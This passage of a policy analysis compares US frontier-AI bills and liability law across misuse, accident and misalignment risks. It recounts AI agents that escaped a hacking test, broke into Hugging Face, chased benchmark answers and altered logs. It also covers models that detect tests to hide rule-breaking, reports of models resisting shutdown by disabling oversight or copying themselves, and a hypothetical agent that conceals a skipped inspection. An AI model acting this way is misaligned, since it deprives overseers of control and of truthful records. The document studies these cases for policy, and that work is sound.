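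The new test for weapons help is less clearly an improvement. A model might collect scattered public facts, put them in order and correct an amateur's mistakes. That could well be expert-level help, but under the federal FRONTIER Act a company could reply that all of it was publicly available. However, a regulator can check fairly easily whether information was available elsewhere, while experts may disagree about what an expert would have said. The Act would also cover a simple but secret detail that took no expertise to pass on.

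Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control", and S. 2938 defines it so broadly that a furniture shop's chatbot qualifies. California's SB 53 excludes trivial cases by requiring an injury, but as a result the state may learn of a dangerous model or stolen weights only after someone has been hurt, since the theft of computer files seldom injures anyone at the time. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. Without a definition, a company could take the phrase to mean a model that nobody can stop, while a regulator could apply it to an agent that ran uncontrolled for a weekend until its developer noticed.

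California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would probably treat the break-in at Hugging Face differently. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the catastrophic thresholds. SB 53's clause on loss of control would apply only if someone had been hurt. Its clause on deception might apply, because the agents reportedly interfered with logs during a test designed to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke deception, though people could still dispute whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape itself would very probably count as loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, while SB 53 allows 15 days.

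### SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

The definitions in SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill, changed a good deal before Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's capability "to be used to enable" certain harms, wording that describes misuse. But one of those harms was $500 million of damage by a model that acted autonomously in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. The drafters apparently started with misuse and then added harm by a model acting on its own.

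The bill as passed used "critical harm" instead. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, this included unsupervised acts by an AI that would be crimes if a human committed them, as well as other comparably grave harms. The final text limited these crimes to those that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It handles the problem that an AI may lack the mental state a crime requires better than SB 53 does, because it names the mental states that count. It would also have covered some accidents, since gross negligence is extreme carelessness.

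The catch-all for comparable harms would have covered the opened dam and many other harms that no drafter had thought of. Companies would have found it harder to plan for, because they could not predict which harms a court would treat as comparable.

SB 1047's list of "AI safety incidents" separated misuse, accidents and misalignment more clearly than its successors do. Inside Global Tech describes four kinds of incident. A model might act autonomously in a way no user had requested, which is close to misalignment. Its weights might be stolen, misused or released by mistake, or might escape. Its technical or administrative controls might fail critically, which is often an accident. Someone might use it without authorization to cause critical harm, which is misuse. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

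Legislators did not always explain the bill in the same terms. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented the bill, with proposed amendments, as a strong framework against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", possibly ending in human extinction. But the definition of "critical harm" did not list loss of control separately. A model that escaped control would have met the definition only if it committed a crime, attacked infrastructure or did something comparably grave.

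After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53 grew out of its June 2025 report. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, but the bill narrowed the duties on companies more consistently than it narrowed the definition of the danger. An earlier committee analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the enacted law covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

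New York's original RAISE Act also addressed "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, replaced the old definition with California's three routes, including the four borrowed crimes. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

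New York's law is much narrower than the argument its supporters made for it. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, quotes a report that lists effects on the labor market alongside hacking, biological attacks and society's loss of control over AI. The amended text does not cover harm to the labor market, so anyone who supported the bill out of concern for jobs got very little from it. S. 2938, by contrast, included a similar mix of concerns in its definition.

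### The three cases under each definition

The cases of the pathogen, the power grid and the altered log show where these definitions differ in practice. Suppose that each case kills or seriously injures more than 50 people and that each model is large enough for the law to cover. (In practice the grid model might fall below the computing-power thresholds in these texts.)

| Definition | Case A: help with a pathogen | Case B: misread sensor data | Case C: hidden rule-breaking |
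|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, "adverse AI incident" | Probably. The model broke its designers' rules if they had trained it to refuse. The weaponization item applies only if the person is an adversary of the US government. | Yes. The failure threatened the reliability of critical infrastructure. | Yes. The agent broke its operator's rules and hid it, which is both loss of control and scheming. |
| FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" | Yes, if the help was not publicly available. | Probably not. There was no weapon, cyberattack, listed crime or evasion of control. | Doubtful. Altering a log is not a listed crime, but hiding a broken rule may be a way of evading the user's control. |
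| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Yes, if the help was expert-level and went beyond public information. | Probably not, for the same reasons. | Doubtful, for the same reasons. |
| SB 1047, "critical harm" | Yes, if the pathogen caused mass casualties. | Doubtful. It depends on whether a person who did the same would have been grossly negligent, or on the catch-all. | Probably. A person who knowingly skipped a safety inspection and hid it could be guilty of a reckless crime. |

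All of the definitions probably cover the pathogen case, though S. 2938 may do so under the wrong heading. They differ most on the power grid case. Leaving it out of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act is defensible, because utility regulators and negligence law already deal with blackouts. But a utility regulator may know very little about why a frontier model misread a sensor.

The altered log is the most troubling case because it is the one that resembles what OpenAI's agents did. "Evading the control" of a user could mean escaping from a computer system or hiding something from the people overseeing the agent. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because a company cannot control what it does not know about. But a developer facing a fine would argue for the first reading, and the wording partly supports it, since a company that can still switch an agent off has arguably kept control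 of it.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would do even less about case C if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, deception counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceives its developer. The agent in case C deceived a customer, the company that had told it to cut costs. S. 2938 covers "designers or operators", so it would include the customer. Adding "or user" to the deception clause would be a small change because the same definitions already use that phrase for evading control. The change would also cover many minor cases, such as a chatbot falsely telling a user it has checked its answer, unless the drafters kept the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk.

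### Where the bills stand

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review therefore covers which models and companies are subject to the law, but not the meaning of "catastrophic risk". In New York, Governor Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

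S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In mid-September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites, so they were using misalignment to argue for a bill that also covers weapons and jobs.

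Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A month later, in response to the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking a September committee session on the bill and new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A containment rule would apply to that break-in more directly than a rule about catastrophes.

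AI bills moved slowly in both chambers. Eleven cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would do nothing on AI before its recess. In the Senate, separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

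Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the result as a mandate to address AI but found it unclear what form that would take. Unenacted bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce S. 2938 and H.R. 9925. Reintroduction would be a convenient time to define loss of control in the FRONTIER Act and to narrow the definition in S. 2938.

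## Which of the risks can testing mandates and shutdown powers reduce?

Most federal bills on frontier AI rely on one of two remedies. A testing mandate is meant to find a danger before it does harm, and a shutdown power is meant to stop harm that has already begun. How well each works depends on whether the risk is misuse, an accident or misalignment. "Testing" covers three activities that need different testers at different times, and a law that doesn't specify which ones it requires may lead to only the easiest being done.

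### What each kind of test can find

A misuse test measures what a determined person could get out of a model. In case A, the request for a pathogen, testers would act as amateurs and see how much more the model helps them than a search engine does. They would also test its safeguards by trying to jailbreak it. It is useful to separate the two results because a model may have a dangerous ability but good safeguards, or weak safeguards but little dangerous ability. A misuse test can show that a danger is real but can never quite rule it out, because a more skilled or more patient attacker may succeed where the testers failed.

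OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of hacking skill, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, measured an ability that criminals could misuse. OpenAI had reduced its usual restrictions on the models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. This is sensible in a misuse test because a thief who steals a model will also try to remove its restrictions. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that supplies software to other machines. They spoiled the benchmark by going after its answers, but the break-in showed that they could hack. Misuse tests are fairly good at showing that an ability exists but worse at predicting harm, which also depends on the victim. For example, changed passwords were enough to stop the attack on the Monterrey water utility.

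An accident test measures how often a system fails in the setting where people use it. Suppose the power company in case B wants to be 95 percent sure that its model misreads the sensors in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions. It needs to see about 30,000 decisions without an error, because a model that failed once in 10,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of making that many correctly. The test decisions must also resemble those on the real grid, including ones made during storms or with broken sensors. The power company can arrange such a test, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot.

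It is hard to judge how well accident testing works in practice, because incident data leaves out the failures that testing prevented. AI failures were the largest group in Hoffmann's 2025 incident data, so either many organisations did not test or their tests missed a good deal. Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 show one limit of testing more clearly. They were partly caused by an internet connection that should not have been there, which nobody could have found by testing the model alone.

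A misalignment test is meant to show what a model does when it has a chance to act against its developer's wishes, but the model may notice the test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in one task out of 100 when it believes that nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will see one violation in 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests gives a better estimate of how often accidents happen, but in this case it would make the estimate more precise while leaving it just as far below the true rate.

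Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo's 2026 Senate testimony about models that recognise tests, and about the reasonable-looking scores of OpenAI's agents, suggests that this is a practical problem. Anthropic's break-ins suggest that the opposite error is also possible, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may behave more recklessly than it otherwise would.

A developer learns something important when a test shows a model resisting oversight or shutdown, but rather little when it doesn't. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, as saying that advanced models in controlled testing tried to disable their own oversight and to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown.

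### Government testing under S. 2938

The testing programme in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is best suited to reducing misuse. Its protocols would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques that testers expect in the real world. Its red teams, the groups who play the attacker, would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". The Department of Energy would keep the testing classified, which also helps against misuse, because publishing the questions that get a model to explain nerve agents would help people who want to misuse it.

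The bill has no comparable instruction for misalignment. It would require the department to report on scheming and self-replication, but not to use tests that a model cannot recognise. It calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but "blind" usually means that the assessors don't know whose product they are testing, and the model could still recognise the test. A more useful provision lets the department demand a model's code, training data and weights. Researchers could then look inside the model for the cause of a deception as well as observe its behaviour, although the bill doesn't require them to.

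Accidents get less attention. The bill's definition of an adverse incident includes threats to the reliability of critical infrastructure, but testers in a government laboratory would examine the model, not how a power company uses it. Only those who design, produce, own or substantially modify a very large system must take part in the testing, so a utility that just rents access to one is exempt.

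S. 2938 prohibits deployment by a company that has not taken part in the tests, but it sets no standard that the model must meet. A company could learn that its model explains nerve agents to anyone who asks, and release it the same day. The sponsors seem to want to gather evidence before setting rules. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is reasonable for misalignment, where the tests are still immature, but harder to defend for weapons, where tests can already show that a danger exists.

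The bill would almost certainly not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. OpenAI had not provided outside access to the prototype, so the ban on deployment would not have applied, and the company could still have run the test when it did.

The duty to supply information covers more than the ban, because it can apply once a company takes steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore have asked about the prototype, although OpenAI might have replied that a model it never meant to release was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The most relevant provision requires the department to develop recommended containment protocols. A good protocol might have closed the hole in the test environment, if OpenAI had chosen to follow it. The department's own red teams would also need a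 protocol, since they would be testing similar models for similar skills.

### Audits and internal use under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act leaves most testing to the companies and focuses more on who checks it. It places greater duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
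| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use for the government, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

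A risk framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the company assesses its models against them. The company must then use the results when deciding whether to release a model and whether to use it internally.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which under the Act means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to apply. A verifier assessing misuse can at least estimate how many people might want a pathogen and how much the model would help them. But two honest verifiers could disagree enormously about the chance that misalignment leads to disaster, and a large enough commercial benefit would outweigh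 almost any estimate that seemed small.

The arrangement still suits misalignment better than a single test before release. The verifier would have continuing access to staff, records and systems, much like the embedded evaluators that Hobbhahn proposed to the Senate. The Act's duties also explicitly cover risks from internal use. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

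The Secretary could limit these emergency orders to particular users or purposes, and so respond to misuse without taking the model away from everybody. By default, an order would also apply to later models that the company trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, because an unwanted aim might pass from one model to the next.

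OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer. A verifier with access to its records would have had a fair chance of noticing the warning signs the company missed from late May. But the verifier's job is to look for catastrophic risk, and an agent using a message board did not obviously threaten 50 lives. The Secretary could hardly have stopped the attack, which lasted only three days. After a critical safety incident the government could order an extra assessment, so the Act would probably have done more to prevent a second break-in than the first.

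The developer would choose the verifier, which is an obvious weakness. To address this, the Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. A careless verifier would face few other penalties, because the Act shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct.

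The FRONTIER Act would do little directly to reduce accidents, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes most malfunctions. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate how organisations use AI. A state could therefore require a power company to test its model on its own grid, which is the right place to test for accidents.

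### Voluntary access before release

For now, the federal government gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to the top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order states that it does not require licensing. Many companies have agreed to share models with government agencies, as BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) notes, but no rule requires them to keep a way to shut those models down.

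Thirty days of testing before release may be enough for experienced red teams to check whether a model will help with weapons or hacking. It is a short time in which to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it does not show how the model will perform on a particular power grid. A model that is never released has no release date to set the testing period, so this arrangement would have missed OpenAI's prototype as well.

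Lawfare describes the system as licensing in practice, because the government has used its legal powers to back it. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lieu's office attributes this to the models' hacking capabilities, a misuse risk, and complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

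### One kill switch bill with two dates

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, offered a different answer in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Reports differ on whether the bill came before or after the break-in at Hugging Face, a difference the dates explain. The headline in Virtualization & Cloud Review says the bill was introduced "just before" the breach, while the BBC describes it as a response to OpenAI's admission.

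| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 13 | Date stamp on the posted draft of the bill |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the bill |

The reports all concern one U.S. House bill, H.R. 9917. The draft existed before the public knew of the break-in, and the sponsors introduced the bill afterwards. The headline is therefore wrong, although the article dates the draft and the disclosures correctly. According to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Moran had introduced a separate bill on AI incident reporting in June. This could add to the confusion.

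### What a shutdown power can stop

The AI Kill Switch Act would initially cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer access to such systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

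| Covered incident | Closest risk |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Misalignment, or misuse if a person is responsible |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Any of the three |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Misalignment |
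| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Misalignment |

The list is mostly about misalignment, but its second item would also cover a deadly blackout caused by an honest error, if the model were large enough. The FRONTIER Act probably would not cover that blackout. The second item could also cover a pathogen made with a jailbroken model, since the developer did not intend the model to help.

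A shutdown works well against an ongoing accident, such as a model that keeps making the same mistake. But switching off a system that balances a power grid could itself cause a blackout. The bill therefore requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability, or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version.

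The bill's most useful provision against misuse is the power to suspend individual accounts. Companies would have to be able to cut off a user who seemed likely to break the law or the terms of service. But the bill does not require them to use that ability, and the government could order a suspension only after a covered incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said in the sponsors' press release that it would empower the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the text mentions credible risk only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare for. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred".

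That wording weakens the sponsors' main argument. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by two incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The second case concerned possible misuse, but the bill is a remedy for models that disobey. It counts a dangerous capability as a covered incident only if the model hides it, so the Secretary could not have used the bill to withdraw Anthropic's models because of their hacking capabilities.

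The break-in at Hugging Face fits better, but not perfectly, because covered incidents have to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the environment OpenAI had built for it. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on the test, because they attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The drafters presumably wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting it each time, which is a good reason for an exemption. The exemption could end as soon as a system reaches anything outside the laboratory, which would serve the same purpose and remove the doubt.

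A switch would also have made little difference that week. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lacked the means to turn its agents off, but it did not know that they had escaped until days after Hugging Face had stopped them. A shutdown power helps only if someone detects the problem in time to use it, and the agents had interfered with logs. The bill makes such concealment a reportable incident, but a company can report only what it discovers. The bill also does not require companies to test their switch against a model that is trying to resist it. The department would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary.

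The shutdown power disappears almost entirely once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers. The bill applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, so a large firm hosting a released model might have to keep a shutdown switch for its own service, but that switch wouldn't affect a criminal running a private copy. According to CNBC (2026), Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill that year and pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". Companies keep these models on their own servers, so shutting them down is at least possible.

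Supporters argue that even an imperfect switch is better than the current situation. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can turn off their models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that brakes would help the industry, because customers would trust developers who could stop their agents. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

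One objection comes from abroad. Other governments have grown wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world, POLITICO reports, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The bill also offers limited protection against mistakes. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but it must obey during the five days the Secretary has to decide. In that time, a wrongful shutdown could seriously harm a hospital that depends on the model.

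### A ban on capabilities

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Meeting either description is enough, whereas under S. 2938 a system must have three characteristics together to count as superintelligence.

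The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A model could fail this review, unlike the tests in S. 2938.

The broadest provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The ban applies even to deployment inside a company. The traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions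 and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

A bill that its sponsors present as protection against uncontrollable machines would therefore also be a strict law against misuse, because help with weapons is dangerous mainly when a person asks for it. The sponsors combined the two dangers in the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described agents that had escaped from AI companies' control, then viruses that people had created with AI and the bioweapons that might follow. Maria Cantwell had moved between the two dangers in a similar way in the Senate Commerce Committee. Combining them does less harm in this bill, because the remedy acts on both. A model that cannot help with a pathogen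 is no use to the amateur in case A, however the request is phrased, though it is also less useful to an honest biologist.

The ban on possession would apply to models that already exist, including those that anyone can download, so keeping a copy of a model with a listed trait would be illegal. The ban would be difficult to enforce on private computers, and it would not reach copies abroad unless other countries agreed, which is one reason the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. Still, the ban attempts to address released models, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly does not cover.

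This is also the only one of these measures that would very probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, assuming OpenAI obeyed it, because the company could not lawfully have kept models with the skill it was trying to measure. The measure would not affect a small model that misread the sensors on a power grid.

The strongest argument against the ban is that it would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether that is a "great" acceleration, but automating the research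 would be enough by itself for the ban to apply. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The trait of deceiving humans could be even broader. A model may deceive its developer to protect its own goal, which is misalignment. It may also write a convincing fraudulent email for a criminal, which is misuse, or bluff in a game of poker, which is neither. The trait could cover almost any capable chatbot unless the regulator read it narrowly. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors presumably want a narrower reading.

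Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical research, lower costs for families and productivity (ITIF, 2026). His argument is reasonable against a rule that covers models now in use, but it doesn't address the danger that the sponsors describe. Steinhauser's position is more telling because his group, the Alliance for Secure AI, backs the AI Kill Switch Act. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

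The sponsors reply that companies have already had a chance to regulate themselves. In their announcement, they say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up with their systems, and they accuse the companies of racing ahead anyway. Some industry staff agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti also reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

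In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The bill would target the danger that Kokotajlo described to the Senate. It would not directly address weapons or fraud, which would need separate legislation. It would also need to define "recursive self-improvement". Reason found that the larger bill, S. 5493, uses the term only once and does not define it.

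## Which of the risks does liability law fit?

Unlike testing mandates and shutdown powers, liability law takes effect only after a harm. It prevents harm only if the prospect of having to pay or go to prison changes what people do beforehand. Politicians who agree on little else about AI have come to favour it. Hawley wants companies to pay for the damage their AI agents cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

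Liability law fits accidents best. It fits misuse less well because a criminal's decision often comes between the developer and the harm, and misalignment less well because rules that depend on what a person intended or could have foreseen are hard to apply to it.

### Four kinds of liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. The victim usually has to show what a careful company would have done differently.

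Under product liability law, a company that makes and sells a product pays if a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings hurts someone. For design defects, many American courts also expect the victim to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used.

Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful and meant no harm. American courts apply this rule to manufacturing defects and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

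Criminal liability leads to punishment, and a prosecutor normally has to prove both the act and the guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

American courts have not fully settled whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. It also points out that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data, which is awkward for product liability law because courts usually judge a product as it was on the day of sale.

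### The three cases in court

Liability law most easily fits Case B, in which a model misreads sensors and the grid fails. Suppose the blackout kills a hospital patient and the family sues the developer. The family does not have to prove intent. Its experts can look for a fault in how the model handled sensor data and suggest a safer design, such as a model that alerts an operator when its sensors disagree. The family could also sue the power company for negligently connecting the model to the switches without a shield. Both companies can estimate how often the model fails and compare the cost of more testing with the damages they might owe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them a fairly clear reason to test.

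In case A, the person who made the pathogen owes compensation to every victim but probably cannot pay it. The victims would therefore sue the developer, who would reply that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument, because a stranger's deliberate crime usually relieves others of liability. A hardware shop, for example, is not liable for a murder that a customer commits with one of its hammers. A defendant can still be liable if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock after several burglaries.

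A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens has foreseen that someone might ask them. Its evaluations could become evidence against it in court, which might tempt it not to look for dangerous abilities. A testing mandate would require it to look, so for misuse, liability and mandatory testing may work better together than either does alone.

Case C is the hardest. Suppose the inspection the agent skipped would have found a cracked boiler, and the boiler explodes and injures several workers. The workers could accuse their employer of supervising the agent carelessly, but the agent had altered the log that a careful supervisor would have checked. If a human employee had done this, the employer would normally have to pay for the employee's wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that this rule applies only when the employee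 has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. An AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot commit one. California's SB 53 handles the problem roughly by treating an AI system's actions as if a human had done them. The institute would prefer to give AI agents duties of their own.

A product claim against the developer is also uncertain. The agent's unwanted aim looks a little like a manufacturing defect, which brings strict liability, because the developer did not get the model it meant to make. But every copy of the model has the same flaw, which makes it look more like a design defect. The workers might then have to identify a training method that would have removed the aim, and researchers do not yet have a reliable one. Foreseeability should become less of an obstacle over time. Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the type of harm, and since the break-ins of 2026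 no large developer can easily claim it never imagined an agent tampering with logs.

| Kind of liability | Case A: help with a pathogen | Case B: misread sensor data | Case C: hidden rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible against the developer if the crime was foreseeable and the safeguards were poor | Good fit, against the developer or the power company | Difficult, because the agent hid what a careful supervisor would have checked |
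| Product liability | Doubtful. The model did what its user wanted, though weak safeguards might count as a defect. | Good fit | Doubtful, because a safer design is hard to name |
| Strict liability, if a law imposed it on developers | The developer pays, unless the user's crime excuses it | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| Criminal liability | Strong against the user, weak against the developer | Little use unless someone was extremely careless | Little use, because no person had a guilty mind |

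The same loss can also have different causes. In a commentary on a Senate bill about consumer AI agents (S. 5051), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to book "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The firm notes that agents can also exceed their authority because of a software error, or because an outsider manipulates them with hidden instructions. The hotel bill could be the same in each case, but if an outsider manipulated the agent, the outsider ought to pay it.

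### Paul Ohm on intent

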